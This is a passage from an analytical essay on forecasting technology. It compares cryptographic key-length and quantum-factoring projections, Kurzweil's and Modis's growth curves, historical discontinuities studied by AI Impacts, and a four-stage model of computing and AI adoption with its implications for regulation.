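| 2020 | 86 bits | 1,881 bits | 829 bits (2020) |

A safe key length should be well above the factoring record, but between 2010 and 2020 the recommended length rose by 512 bits while the record rose by only 61, from 768 to 829. On Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, attackers should have become able to factor numbers about 20,000 times as hard over that decade. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best factoring method for ordinary computers, the 829-bit number was only about six times as hard to factor as the 768-bit one.

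The two record-setting teams reported using similar amounts of computing, about 2,000 and 2,700 years on a single processor core, so part of the explanation is that researchers didn't try much harder. Academic records reflect how much computing researchers chose to use, and a government might have gone much further in secret. The other likely reason is that Lenstra and Verheul extrapolated from an unusually inventive period. Mathematicians introduced several new factoring methods in the 1970s and 1980s, ending with the number field sieve, and have improved on it only gradually since.

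A forecast of factorisation records is a cleaner test. In 2000 the mathematician Richard Brent fitted a line to the cube root of the number of digits in past records, which should grow roughly linearly if hardware improves steadily. The line reached 768 bits in about 2010, and researchers finished that factorisation in December 2009. The method would therefore have looked very accurate in 2010, but its later predictions were too early. The line reached 829 bits in about 2012, eight years before the actual factorisation, and 1,024 bits in 2018, when nobody had publicly managed it.

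These errors did little damage because users who followed the projections had longer keys than they needed against ordinary computers. The longer keys required some extra processing.

### Quantum computers and the limits of longer keys

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Cryptographers knew this when they made their projections, but they had no record of useful quantum machines to extrapolate from. Longer RSA keys can offset Moore's law, but they do little to reduce the quantum threat. Moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies an ordinary attacker's work by about 65,000. For a quantum attacker, it triples the number of basic operations and increases the number of error-corrected qubits needed by less than half, based on the estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney,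 2025).

Qubits are the units in which a quantum computer stores information. They make so many errors that engineers plan to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. Current machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. The number needed to break RSA has been falling, so a forecast of when quantum computers could do it has to account for that decline as well as the growth in the machines.

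In 2019 Gidney, who works at Google, and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025 Gidney had cut the estimate to under a million qubits and under a week, under the same hardware assumptions, including one error per thousand operations. He built on a discovery by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that the calculation can be done approximately, using remainders from division by many small primes, so the machine never has to store the full-size intermediate numbers. He also stored each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, and used a more efficient way to prepare the special states that the calculation consumes.

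Part of the saving in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours comes to 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's figures before he rounded them up, 897,864 qubits for about five days, come to 107 million. The total fell by only a third, while the number of qubits fell by a factor of more than twenty. The number of qubits is probably more important for predicting the first successful attack, because large machines are hard to build and an attacker can usually wait a week.

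Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Within a year, other researchers had changed those assumptions, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, February 2026) put the requirement below 100,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), written by a mostly Google team that includes Gidney, points out that this design connects each qubit to ten others, uses error-correcting codes that have not yet been thoroughly simulated, and would run for nearly a month. The team thinks a larger but simpler machine is probably easier to build. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports a March 2026 estimate as low as 10,000 qubits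 made from single atoms. Babbush and colleagues say that operations on such atoms are a hundred to a thousand times slower than on the superconducting circuits Google uses.

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives the number of qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer as about a billion in 2010 and about a million in 2025. That is ten halvings in fifteen years, or one every 18 months, the same pace as the old rule for computing speed. Extending this trend gives 10,000 qubits in 2035 and a single qubit in 2055, which is absurd. The requirement must level off somewhere, but the trend doesn't show where, and estimates that use bolder hardware assumptions have already reached 10,000.

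Future forecasters may have less published research to work with. Babbush and colleagues also estimated that fewer than half a million qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. But they withheld the circuits, arguing that details of better attacks could now help criminals. They published a cryptographic proof that they have circuits of the stated size, which outsiders can check without learning the circuits' design. If others do the same, or publish nothing, public estimates will lag behind the best unpublished ones.

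A new algorithm can also break a cipher that quantum computers don't threaten. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack on SIKE that no projection of hardware costs could have predicted. NIST was considering SIKE as a replacement for encryption that quantum computers could break, and the attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core.

### Dates that don't depend on a forecast

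NIST had planned to disallow public-key systems with 112 bits of security, including 2,048-bit RSA, at the start of 2031. Under the 2024 draft of its quantum transition plan, NIST would instead "deprecate" these systems after 2030, meaning that users could continue at their own risk, and would disallow RSA of every length after 2035. The threat from quantum computers would thus extend the permitted use of 2,048-bit RSA by five years, presumably because NIST didn't want organisations to move to longer RSA keys and then have to replace RSA altogether.

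Gidney supports the dates because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow," not because he expects a large enough quantum computer by 2030. Lenstra and Verheul used the trend to make their best guess about attackers and chose key lengths to match, whereas Gidney considers what would happen if such a guess were wrong. A late migration could expose years of secrets, while an early one mostly costs money, so he would rather act before the evidence is clear.

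In 2026 the US government moved part of the schedule forward. An executive order of 22 June requires federal agencies, by the end of 2030, to change how their most important systems establish secret keys and, by the end of 2031, to change their digital signatures (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). NIST finalised its plan on 27 October and kept 2030 and 2035 as the general dates (MeriTalk, *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*). Symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security can stay in use.

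Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. She was thinking of attackers who copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. The risk to such data depends on how long it must stay secret. A medical record intercepted in 2030 that must remain private for twenty years is safe only if no attacker has a machine that can decrypt it before 2050.

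Earlier migrations give another reason to worry. NIST says that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, because suppliers have to update their products before customers can buy and install them. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. At the historical pace, organisations would finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting even the 2035 date would require them to move almost as fast as the fastest past migration.

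## Kurzweil, Modis and the dispute over the shape of technological growth

The cryptographers extended one trend, the falling cost of computing, by ten or twenty years. Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions Luu rated far less accurate than Kurzweil himself did, extends a trend in technology as a whole and puts dates on what he expects to follow. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can. By 2045 he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity.

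Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks this cannot happen because all growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil used some of Modis's data, so they disagree mainly about which curve to fit to the past.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters wrongly expect progress to continue at its current rate, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He argues that the rate rises because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and because a technology that works well attracts more money.

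Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. A method such as shrinking transistors eventually runs out of potential, so its growth follows an S-curve. Engineers then switch to another method and growth continues. In his later work he calls the result a "cascade of S-curves". Each curve is steeper than the one before, and together they make an exponential.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Their speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over.

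If this pattern holds, a forecaster can estimate when an advance will arrive without knowing much about it. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every year and that some advance needs a million times more than we have today. The advance will then take 20 years. If the forecaster has underestimated the requirement by a factor of a thousand, it will arrive only ten years later. But if growth levels off below the requirement, the advance will never arrive, so the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

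Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to progress in general. He says its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years adds up to about 14,800 such years over a century, and he also expects the doubling time to shrink. But nobody can measure a "year of progress". We can look up the speed and price of a computer sold in 2025, but not the amount of progress made that year, so the general law has much weaker support than the computing trend.

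The year 2045 isn't a special point on the curve. An exponential never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil himself says that growth rates will stay finite. He uses "the Singularity" to mean change so fast that it looks like a rupture to the people living through it, so dating it requires a judgment about how fast that is.

### Earlier curves that ran to infinity

Others have fitted curves that do reach infinity on a definite date. The American historian Henry Adams measured how quickly coal extraction was doubling and in 1904 announced a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output has doubled only three or four times since 1900.

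The physicist Heinz von Foerster did something similar with human population, using a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. According to *1960* (Alexander, 2019), von Foerster's equations matched past data very closely and gave 13 November 2026 as the end of the world. The growth rate of the world's population began to fall in the 1960s, soon after he published.

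Adams and von Foerster both had real data, and von Foerster's curve fitted well. But a formula that predicts an infinite amount of anything physical on a given date must fail before that date, and the past data don't show how long before.

### Modis's reply

Modis models growth under competition with the logistic equation. Growth in each period is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still possible. A few rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly because there are few of them, and a full field of rabbits grows slowly because there is little grass left. The solution is

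X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ this is almost exactly an exponential.

Modis answers the cascade argument by saying that the series of small S-curves makes up a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil doesn't deny this, but replied that they disagree only about when the larger curve will level off. He puts that well after the Singularity, and so at a higher level than Modis does.

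Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tries to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from the point at which it visibly separates from an exponential. When growth has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the logistic by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the logistic's value. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks most people would notice. A process that still looks exponential should therefore be below 13% of its ceiling, with at least a sevenfold increase to come.

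He also needs an upper limit on future growth, and his argument for one is weaker. He says that a process below about 10% of its ceiling cannot seriously affect society, and compares it to a seedling small enough for a rabbit to eat. In his examples (US oil production, world population and Moore's law), growth starts to look explosive at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. This would leave at most a 14-fold increase, far too little for a Singularity. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, calls the separation of the curves his simplest and most fundamental argument.

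But he chose the three examples and decided where the explosive moment fell in each. Computers are a clear exception to his rule. By 2000 they had already transformed banking, office work and communication, even though the leading processors had only tens of millions of transistors, less than 0.1% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

### What early measurements can show

The curves are also harder to tell apart than the 13% rule suggests. Suppose an exponential gives readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A logistic curve with the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 100 gives 0.99, 1.96, 3.85 and 7.41. The fourth readings differ by about 7%, which careful measurement might detect.

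A forecaster doesn't know the initial growth rate, though, and has to estimate it from the same readings. The last column below shows the exponential that best fits the logistic figures (by least squares on the logarithms):

| Period | Original exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Exponential fitted to the logistic figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.85 | 3.81 |
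| 3 | 8 | 7.41 | 7.46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | about 820 |

The fitted exponential comes within 1% of all four early readings but is nine times too high at period 10. Modis's example of US oil shows the same problem. An exponential fitted cumulative output about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when output had reached roughly 20% of its eventual ceiling.

The problem is just as bad for someone who fits an S-curve, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and concluded that it had levelled off in the United States at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini give a later figure of about 92%, still rising. Modis also expected use outside the US and the European Union to reach a temporary ceiling of 33%, which it has far exceeded.

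Modis presented the internet forecast as a rough indication and accepted that later data could change the curve. Internet use was an unusually easy case, because the share of people online cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows the maximum for computing power or machine abilities, so a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve could be wrong by a much larger factor.

### Is the dispute empirical?

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think data cannot settle such arguments. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across many tasks) to transform society, and skeptics, who don't. In their view, the two camps disagree mainly about history and philosophy, even when they seem to be arguing about technology.

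Each camp has to answer three questions. First, can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it if it did? Second, how far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast? Kurzweil draws his curve from the start of the universe, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years out. Third, will technological growth speed up, stay steady or stall?

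For this last question they describe three possible worlds, which depend on how bottlenecks (B) and innovations (I) grow. Bottlenecks are problems that hold up progress elsewhere, such as a slow industry that several others depend on.

| World | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | B > I | Each advance takes more time and effort than the last |
| Steady state | B = I | New ideas keep pace with harder problems |
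| Singularity | B < I | Each advance makes the next one cheaper |

They think the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, since they need a favourable answer to all three questions. But they also criticise Modis for treating the S-curve as a law of nature. The curve suits a rabbit population, whose food supply limits its growth. Applying it to the whole history of technology assumes the limit that Modis is trying to prove.

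Surveys of experts don't avoid these assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied instead on surveys to suggest that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys. Many of these respondents may have expected human-level AI because they already believed in something like Kurzweil's curve.

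Their claim that the dispute isn't empirical is only partly right. Whether a machine could truly understand anything may be a philosophical question, but the choice between the three worlds depends at least partly on things we can measure. As in the chip industry, progress stays steady only if research effort grows as fast as research productivity falls. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that productivity halves about every 13 years across the economy. If AI systems can do research, effort could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Economists can measure these rates at least roughly, although the rates may change.

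Both men have also made forecasts specific enough to check:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001: Moore's law will end by 2019 | Transistor counts were still rising in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: computing speed per dollar doubles every year, and the doubling time is shrinking | Roughly 13 doublings between 2001 and 2025 |
| Modis, 2005: US internet use has levelled off at 72% | About 92% |
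| Modis, 2012: the number of transistors on a chip will rise at most eightfold | A rise of about 26-fold in ten years |
| Modis, 2012: US economic growth will slow steadily from 2013 | About 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, slightly faster than in the decade before |

The 13 doublings come from comparing a desktop processor of 2001, which could do about 6 billion calculations a second, with a $1,000 graphics card of 2025, which could do about 50 trillion. The low-precision arithmetic common in AI would add four or five doublings, but the total would still be less than the 24 that Kurzweil's rate required. The 26-fold rise in transistors is from Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which had 3.1 billion, to the H100. The H100 is a different type of chip with about one and a half times the area, but the forecast is still far off after allowing for these differences.

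Kurzweil overestimated the speed of the computing trend, and Modis repeatedly announced ceilings that growth then passed. Kurzweil's general picture was more accurate than his numbers. When processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, graphics chips that do many calculations at once took over much of the growth, as the cascade of successive technologies would suggest. His predicted date for human-level AI has not arrived yet.

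Other forecasts cannot be scored. Modis calculated that an exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. That seems not to have happened, but it is unclear whether it counts against Kurzweil. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, 2025 should have brought about five and a half years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil put the whole twentieth century at 25 such years, so by his reckoning 2025 should have produced only about a fifth as many milestones as that century. People would also have to agree on what a milestone is. Fisher and Severini are right about claims this broad.

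They also argue that belief in the trend can help sustain it. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would do anything to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the winner would gain so much. Companies and governments that expect such machines will spend heavily to build them before their rivals do, which makes the machines more likely. Whether AI progress follows the trend therefore depends partly on whether investors keep expecting it to.

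### Searching the record for jumps

Kurzweil and Modis both draw smooth curves, but a technology can also leap far ahead of its trend. The research group AI Impacts searched the historical record for such leaps, which it calls discontinuities, to learn whether one is likely in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a leap by how many years ahead of the trend it came.

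Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

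The group examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events responsible. They include the first intercontinental missile, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, and the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was about 13 metres. The first nuclear weapons had an explosive power per unit of weight that would have taken about 7,000 more years to reach at the previous rate of progress.

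Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. The other trend was the winning error rate in a contest for labelling images. It fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012, when the winner was AlexNet, a neural network whose success persuaded many researchers to take up the method. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, the last drop would have taken about four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years early.

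This is weak evidence that AI will progress smoothly. The AlexNet trend rests on only two years of earlier results, and both records end before the recent jumps in AI scores. Counting in years also makes leaps look small in a fast-moving field. If a measure has been doubling every year, an AI system a hundred times better than expected is less than seven years ahead of the trend, and one ten years ahead would have to be more than a thousand times better.

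### How common jumps are

AI Impacts (2019) treats its 32% figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will have a large jump. The group collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It then chose the cases that looked promising, which made large jumps more common in its sample than among technologies in general. The bound is loose partly because some of the records were short and may have missed other jumps.

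The chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year was much lower, averaging 0.1% per trend. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends, so a forecaster who ignores them will be right in nearly every year but miss a sizeable part of the total progress.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors weren't looking for discontinuities. He judged that 19 plausibly had a discontinuity of some size, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%. He guessed that only about four of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

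Sempere's sample is better, but his judgements are rougher, since he mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and decided for himself. When he posted the table in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers disputed several entries. He had listed the MOSFET, a type of transistor introduced in 1959, as a possible big discontinuity because it made integrated circuits practical. They pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate when they appeared. For cryptography, he had chosen the one-time pad, an unbreakable but inconvenient cipher, while one reader would have chosen the invention of public-key encryption in 1976.

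A more important objection was that his figure covers the whole history of a field. One commenter accepted 24% on those terms but thought the chance of a big jump at the particular point when AI reaches general intelligence was well below 5%. If a field's history lasts a century and a jump is equally likely in every decade, a 24% chance overall means less than 3% per decade. Anyone who expects a jump at a particular moment therefore needs a further reason, for example that general intelligence works differently from anything current systems do. That commenter and others in the discussion disagreed about this.

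### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A quarry owner would have cared about cost, but an air force cared about weight because a bomber can carry only so much. With nuclear weapons, one aircraft could suddenly do the work of a very large fleet. Someone trying to anticipate the danger had to pick the measure that limited what an attacker could do.

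The assumed shape of the earlier trend can have an even larger effect. According to Grace, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500. If the earlier trend was linear, reaching 4,500 would have taken about three million years. If it was exponential, these rounded figures give about 5,600 years, fairly close to the published 7,000.

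The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships. A hyperbola fitted the warships better, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. But the same hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

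A measure can also exaggerate the importance of an advance. The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in its other measures. People can push one feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice the others. Similarly, an AI system might suddenly become much better at one dangerous task while a broad average of its abilities hardly changes.

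### Jumps and warning time

In the example of the 95-year discontinuity, suppose that the technology becomes dangerous at 800 units and that safeguards take 20 years to build. From 600 units, the old trend would take 100 years to reach the danger level, so people could safely wait 80 years before starting. If the jump comes after five years, they needed to start 15 years before the trend reached 600. AI Impacts suggests that if AI is likely to jump, researchers should spend less time estimating when current trends will reach human-level ability and more time working out how to prepare or get a warning.

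Some jumps in one measurement can be anticipated by watching another. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aircraft for years before 1957, but none could reach another continent, so they didn't affect the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. When they had the range, the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this. A similar jump happened in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, and the first to cross the Atlantic without stopping averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

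Nuclear weapons arrived with much less warning. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Nobody could have predicted the bomb from earlier trends in explosives, and by the time scientists understood that it was possible, building one was already worth an enormous effort.

Even a smooth trend can surprise people who aren't following it. A few specialists may watch a number rise for years while the governments and companies that would have to respond know nothing about it.

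After a discontinuity, the old trend may be a poor guide to later progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound was 140 years ahead of that trend, and the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between discontinuities and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, people should expect the next advance after a discontinuity much sooner than the old trend suggests.

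## The four-stage account of personal computers, the web and AI

Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about which curve to draw, but both based theirs on measurements. People who argue from stages have only the order of events. Some of them trust it a lot, and *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI*, in Communications of the ACM, even calls the past "a blueprint".

*Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) argued that personal computers and the World Wide Web had gone through the same four stages, and that AI would too. All four authors worked at the IT services company Cognizant, and Miikkulainen also worked at the University of Texas at Austin. They revised the article in 2025, but the 2019 version is a better test of the prediction because they wrote it before ChatGPT.

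### The same order twice

Miikkulainen and colleagues call the first stage standardization. It begins when companies rush to sell the results of years of research. In the late 1970s a buyer could choose between the Altair 8800, the Commodore PET, the Apple II and the TRS-80, and software for one generally wouldn't run on the others. IBM's personal computer of 1981 had an open architecture, so other manufacturers could build compatible machines and programmers could write for all of them. HTML, the common format for web pages, standardized online information, which until then only specialists had known how to reach.

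In the second stage, usability, companies make the product easy enough for people without training to use. The Apple Macintosh (1984) and later Windows let people click on pictures instead of typing commands. On the web, style sheets separated a page's content from its appearance, which made visual design easier. In the third stage, consumerization, the iPhone hid the computer behind its apps, and "Web 2.0" sites such as Facebook and YouTube let anyone publish. In the last stage, foundationalization, the technology becomes infrastructure that people rarely notice, like plumbing.

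| Stage | Computers | The web | AI, as forecast in 2019 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | IBM PC | HTML | Systems that work together | Define standards |
| Usability | Macintosh, Windows | Style sheets | AI that non-experts can use | Keep markets open and competitive |
| Consumerization | iPhone and app store | Web 2.0, social networks | AI that consumers build | Watch and learn before regulating |
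| Foundationalization | Cloud computing | Digital economy | An economy based on AI | Have people set the objectives |

Each stage has its own danger. In the first, without standards, one company's products don't work with another's. In the second, companies compete on ease of use, and one of them may shut out the rest, as Microsoft did in the late 1990s by bundling its browser with Windows. Miikkulainen and colleagues say that browser innovation then stopped for several years. The third stage brought false content and loss of privacy. In the fourth, people depend on systems that a few companies control, such as the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

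The four stages leave out viruses and online fraud, which also spread with personal computers and the web. The article's introduction does mention that AI is vulnerable to new security risks.

The most controversial advice is for the third stage, in which Miikkulainen and colleagues want governments to leave consumer AI alone until regulation becomes "absolutely necessary". They argue that people would probably have created much less if governments had regulated Facebook and YouTube like traditional media from the beginning.

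### AI took the stages out of order

In 2019 Miikkulainen and colleagues placed AI roughly where computing had been in the 1970s, just before standardization. The public began using AI before that standardization happened. According to *Dawn of the dialogue* (Procko, Elvira and Ochoa, 2024), people had until recently used AI in only two contexts, theoretical (mathematics and research) and technical (programming and training). Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, added another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone who could type could use it. A year later, paying customers could build their own versions by describing what they wanted, which is very close to the forecast for the third stage.

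At about that time, *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) still treated standardization as a process that publicly run AI could speed up. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI applications to files, databases and other tools, only in November 2024. Connecting each of 10 applications to each of 100 tools separately would take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and tool has to support it only once, for a total of 110 implementations. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025.

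Security standards took longer still. In 2025, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, said it was the right time to start developing them for systems in which several AI agents work together. ITU also reported that a Chinese ministry's technical committee had launched a project on agent security. NIST, the US standards institute, has a programme for voluntary agent standards, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The people discussing that programme referred back to TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, which came decades before the internet was in mass use.

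One likely reason for the reversal is that language models removed much of the need for the standards Miikkulainen and colleagues had in mind for connecting a language generator to vision, translation and speech systems. By 2024 a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o, could take in text, images and speech and reply aloud in many languages. Nobody had to agree on how the parts would communicate, because one company had trained them together. The need for standards returned when people wanted models to work with other companies' software.

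In 2017, Facebook and Microsoft introduced ONNX, a shared format for moving neural networks between software packages. A defender of the model could cite it to argue that AI did have standards before 2022. But Miikkulainen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that AI had "few standards", so they evidently meant something more than a format like ONNX.

The model defines the third stage differently for each technology, so a defender could also dispute when it began. The stage meant that anyone could use computers, contribute to the web, or build AI systems. Under any of these definitions, it began before the common protocols arrived. Someone in 2019 who used the model to predict when the public would take up AI would have watched for interoperable systems and had no warning of ChatGPT.

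### What two cases can support

The histories of personal computers and the web have the same four stages, which looks like good evidence of a pattern. Four stages can come in 24 orders, so if the order were random, the web's stages would come in the same order as those of computers only about 4% of the time.

That figure applies only if nobody could choose among milestones. If each stage has three plausible milestones and all twelve fall at random times, someone who knows the dates can pick one per stage and get the desired order about 53% of the time.

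Miikkulainen and colleagues could have chosen other milestones. They used style sheets, which the web's standards body first recommended in December 1996, as the usability milestone for the web. Mosaic, a 1993 browser that showed pictures alongside text, would be at least as good a choice. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, so the digital economy arguably started before style sheets. Amazon also began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, a year before the iPhone, which puts the cloud before the consumer stage. Kahn and Wiener predicted metered computing in 1967, when it was already a business.

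They could answer that a stage starts when a change becomes widespread, and that online shopping was tiny in 1995. That is reasonable, but it doesn't fit their use of the Macintosh to mark when computers became usable, because the Macintosh always sold far fewer units than IBM-compatible machines. It also isn't surprising that the fourth stage came last twice, since a technology can't become everyday infrastructure before large numbers of people use it.

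Even with fair milestones, two cases are only weak evidence that most technologies follow this order. If only 22% did, two chosen at random would both follow it about 5% of the time.

Personal computers and the web weren't chosen at random, and they aren't independent cases. People reached the web through personal computers, and later used social networks on their phones. The economist Carlota Perez counts all information and communications technology since the 1970s as a single revolution, one of five since the 1770s. On her view, the two cases that Miikkulainen and colleagues describe are one case, and AI is a later part of it.

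This closeness does have an advantage. The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review, warns against superficial comparisons between AI and inventions like the microscope. It treats digital computing as the right history to study because AI has always needed large-scale computing infrastructure. Miikkulainen and colleagues therefore probably chose relevant cases, but they have very few.

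*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) divides the same decades into four revolutions: personal computers, the internet, mobile networks and AI. Miikkulainen and colleagues treat the smartphone as the third stage of computing, while Makrehchi places it in a separate revolution. He looks for patterns that recur in each revolution, such as falling costs and wider use of products that are still made by only a few producers. These patterns can all occur at once, so his account doesn't depend on putting the stages in the right order, but it also gives less indication of what will happen next.

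### Waiting to regulate

The order of the stages matters most for the advice to delay regulation. The first stage was supposed to produce technical standards and "standards of trust", which were ways to certify that an AI system is fair, safe and able to detect its own limits. Governments could then have watched consumer AI develop with those checks in place. Because consumer AI came first, the same advice meant watching it develop without those checks.

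Delay also exposes more people to harm when a technology spreads quickly. Suppose lawmakers need three years to write and enforce a rule after a harm becomes visible. The number of people exposed will double in that time if the number of users doubles every three years, but it will grow 64-fold if the number of users doubles every six months, unless there are too few potential users left for that growth to continue.

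Some decent arguments for waiting don't depend on the four stages. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that the best policy comes from experience, and that early rules cut the learning short. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the policy analyst Dean Ball, Ball worries that premature rules could commit governments to solving the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real issue is concentration of power. They could also lock in the wrong tools, or give the job to institutions that AI companies have captured.

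An example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) supports arguments both for and against waiting to regulate. In the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and they neglected the boilers, which could explode. They feared the wrong thing, which is Ball's point. But the boilers were dangerous from the start, and waiting for enough explosions to learn from would have cost lives. The Regulatory Review opposes waiting, which it compares to letting pollution run its course.

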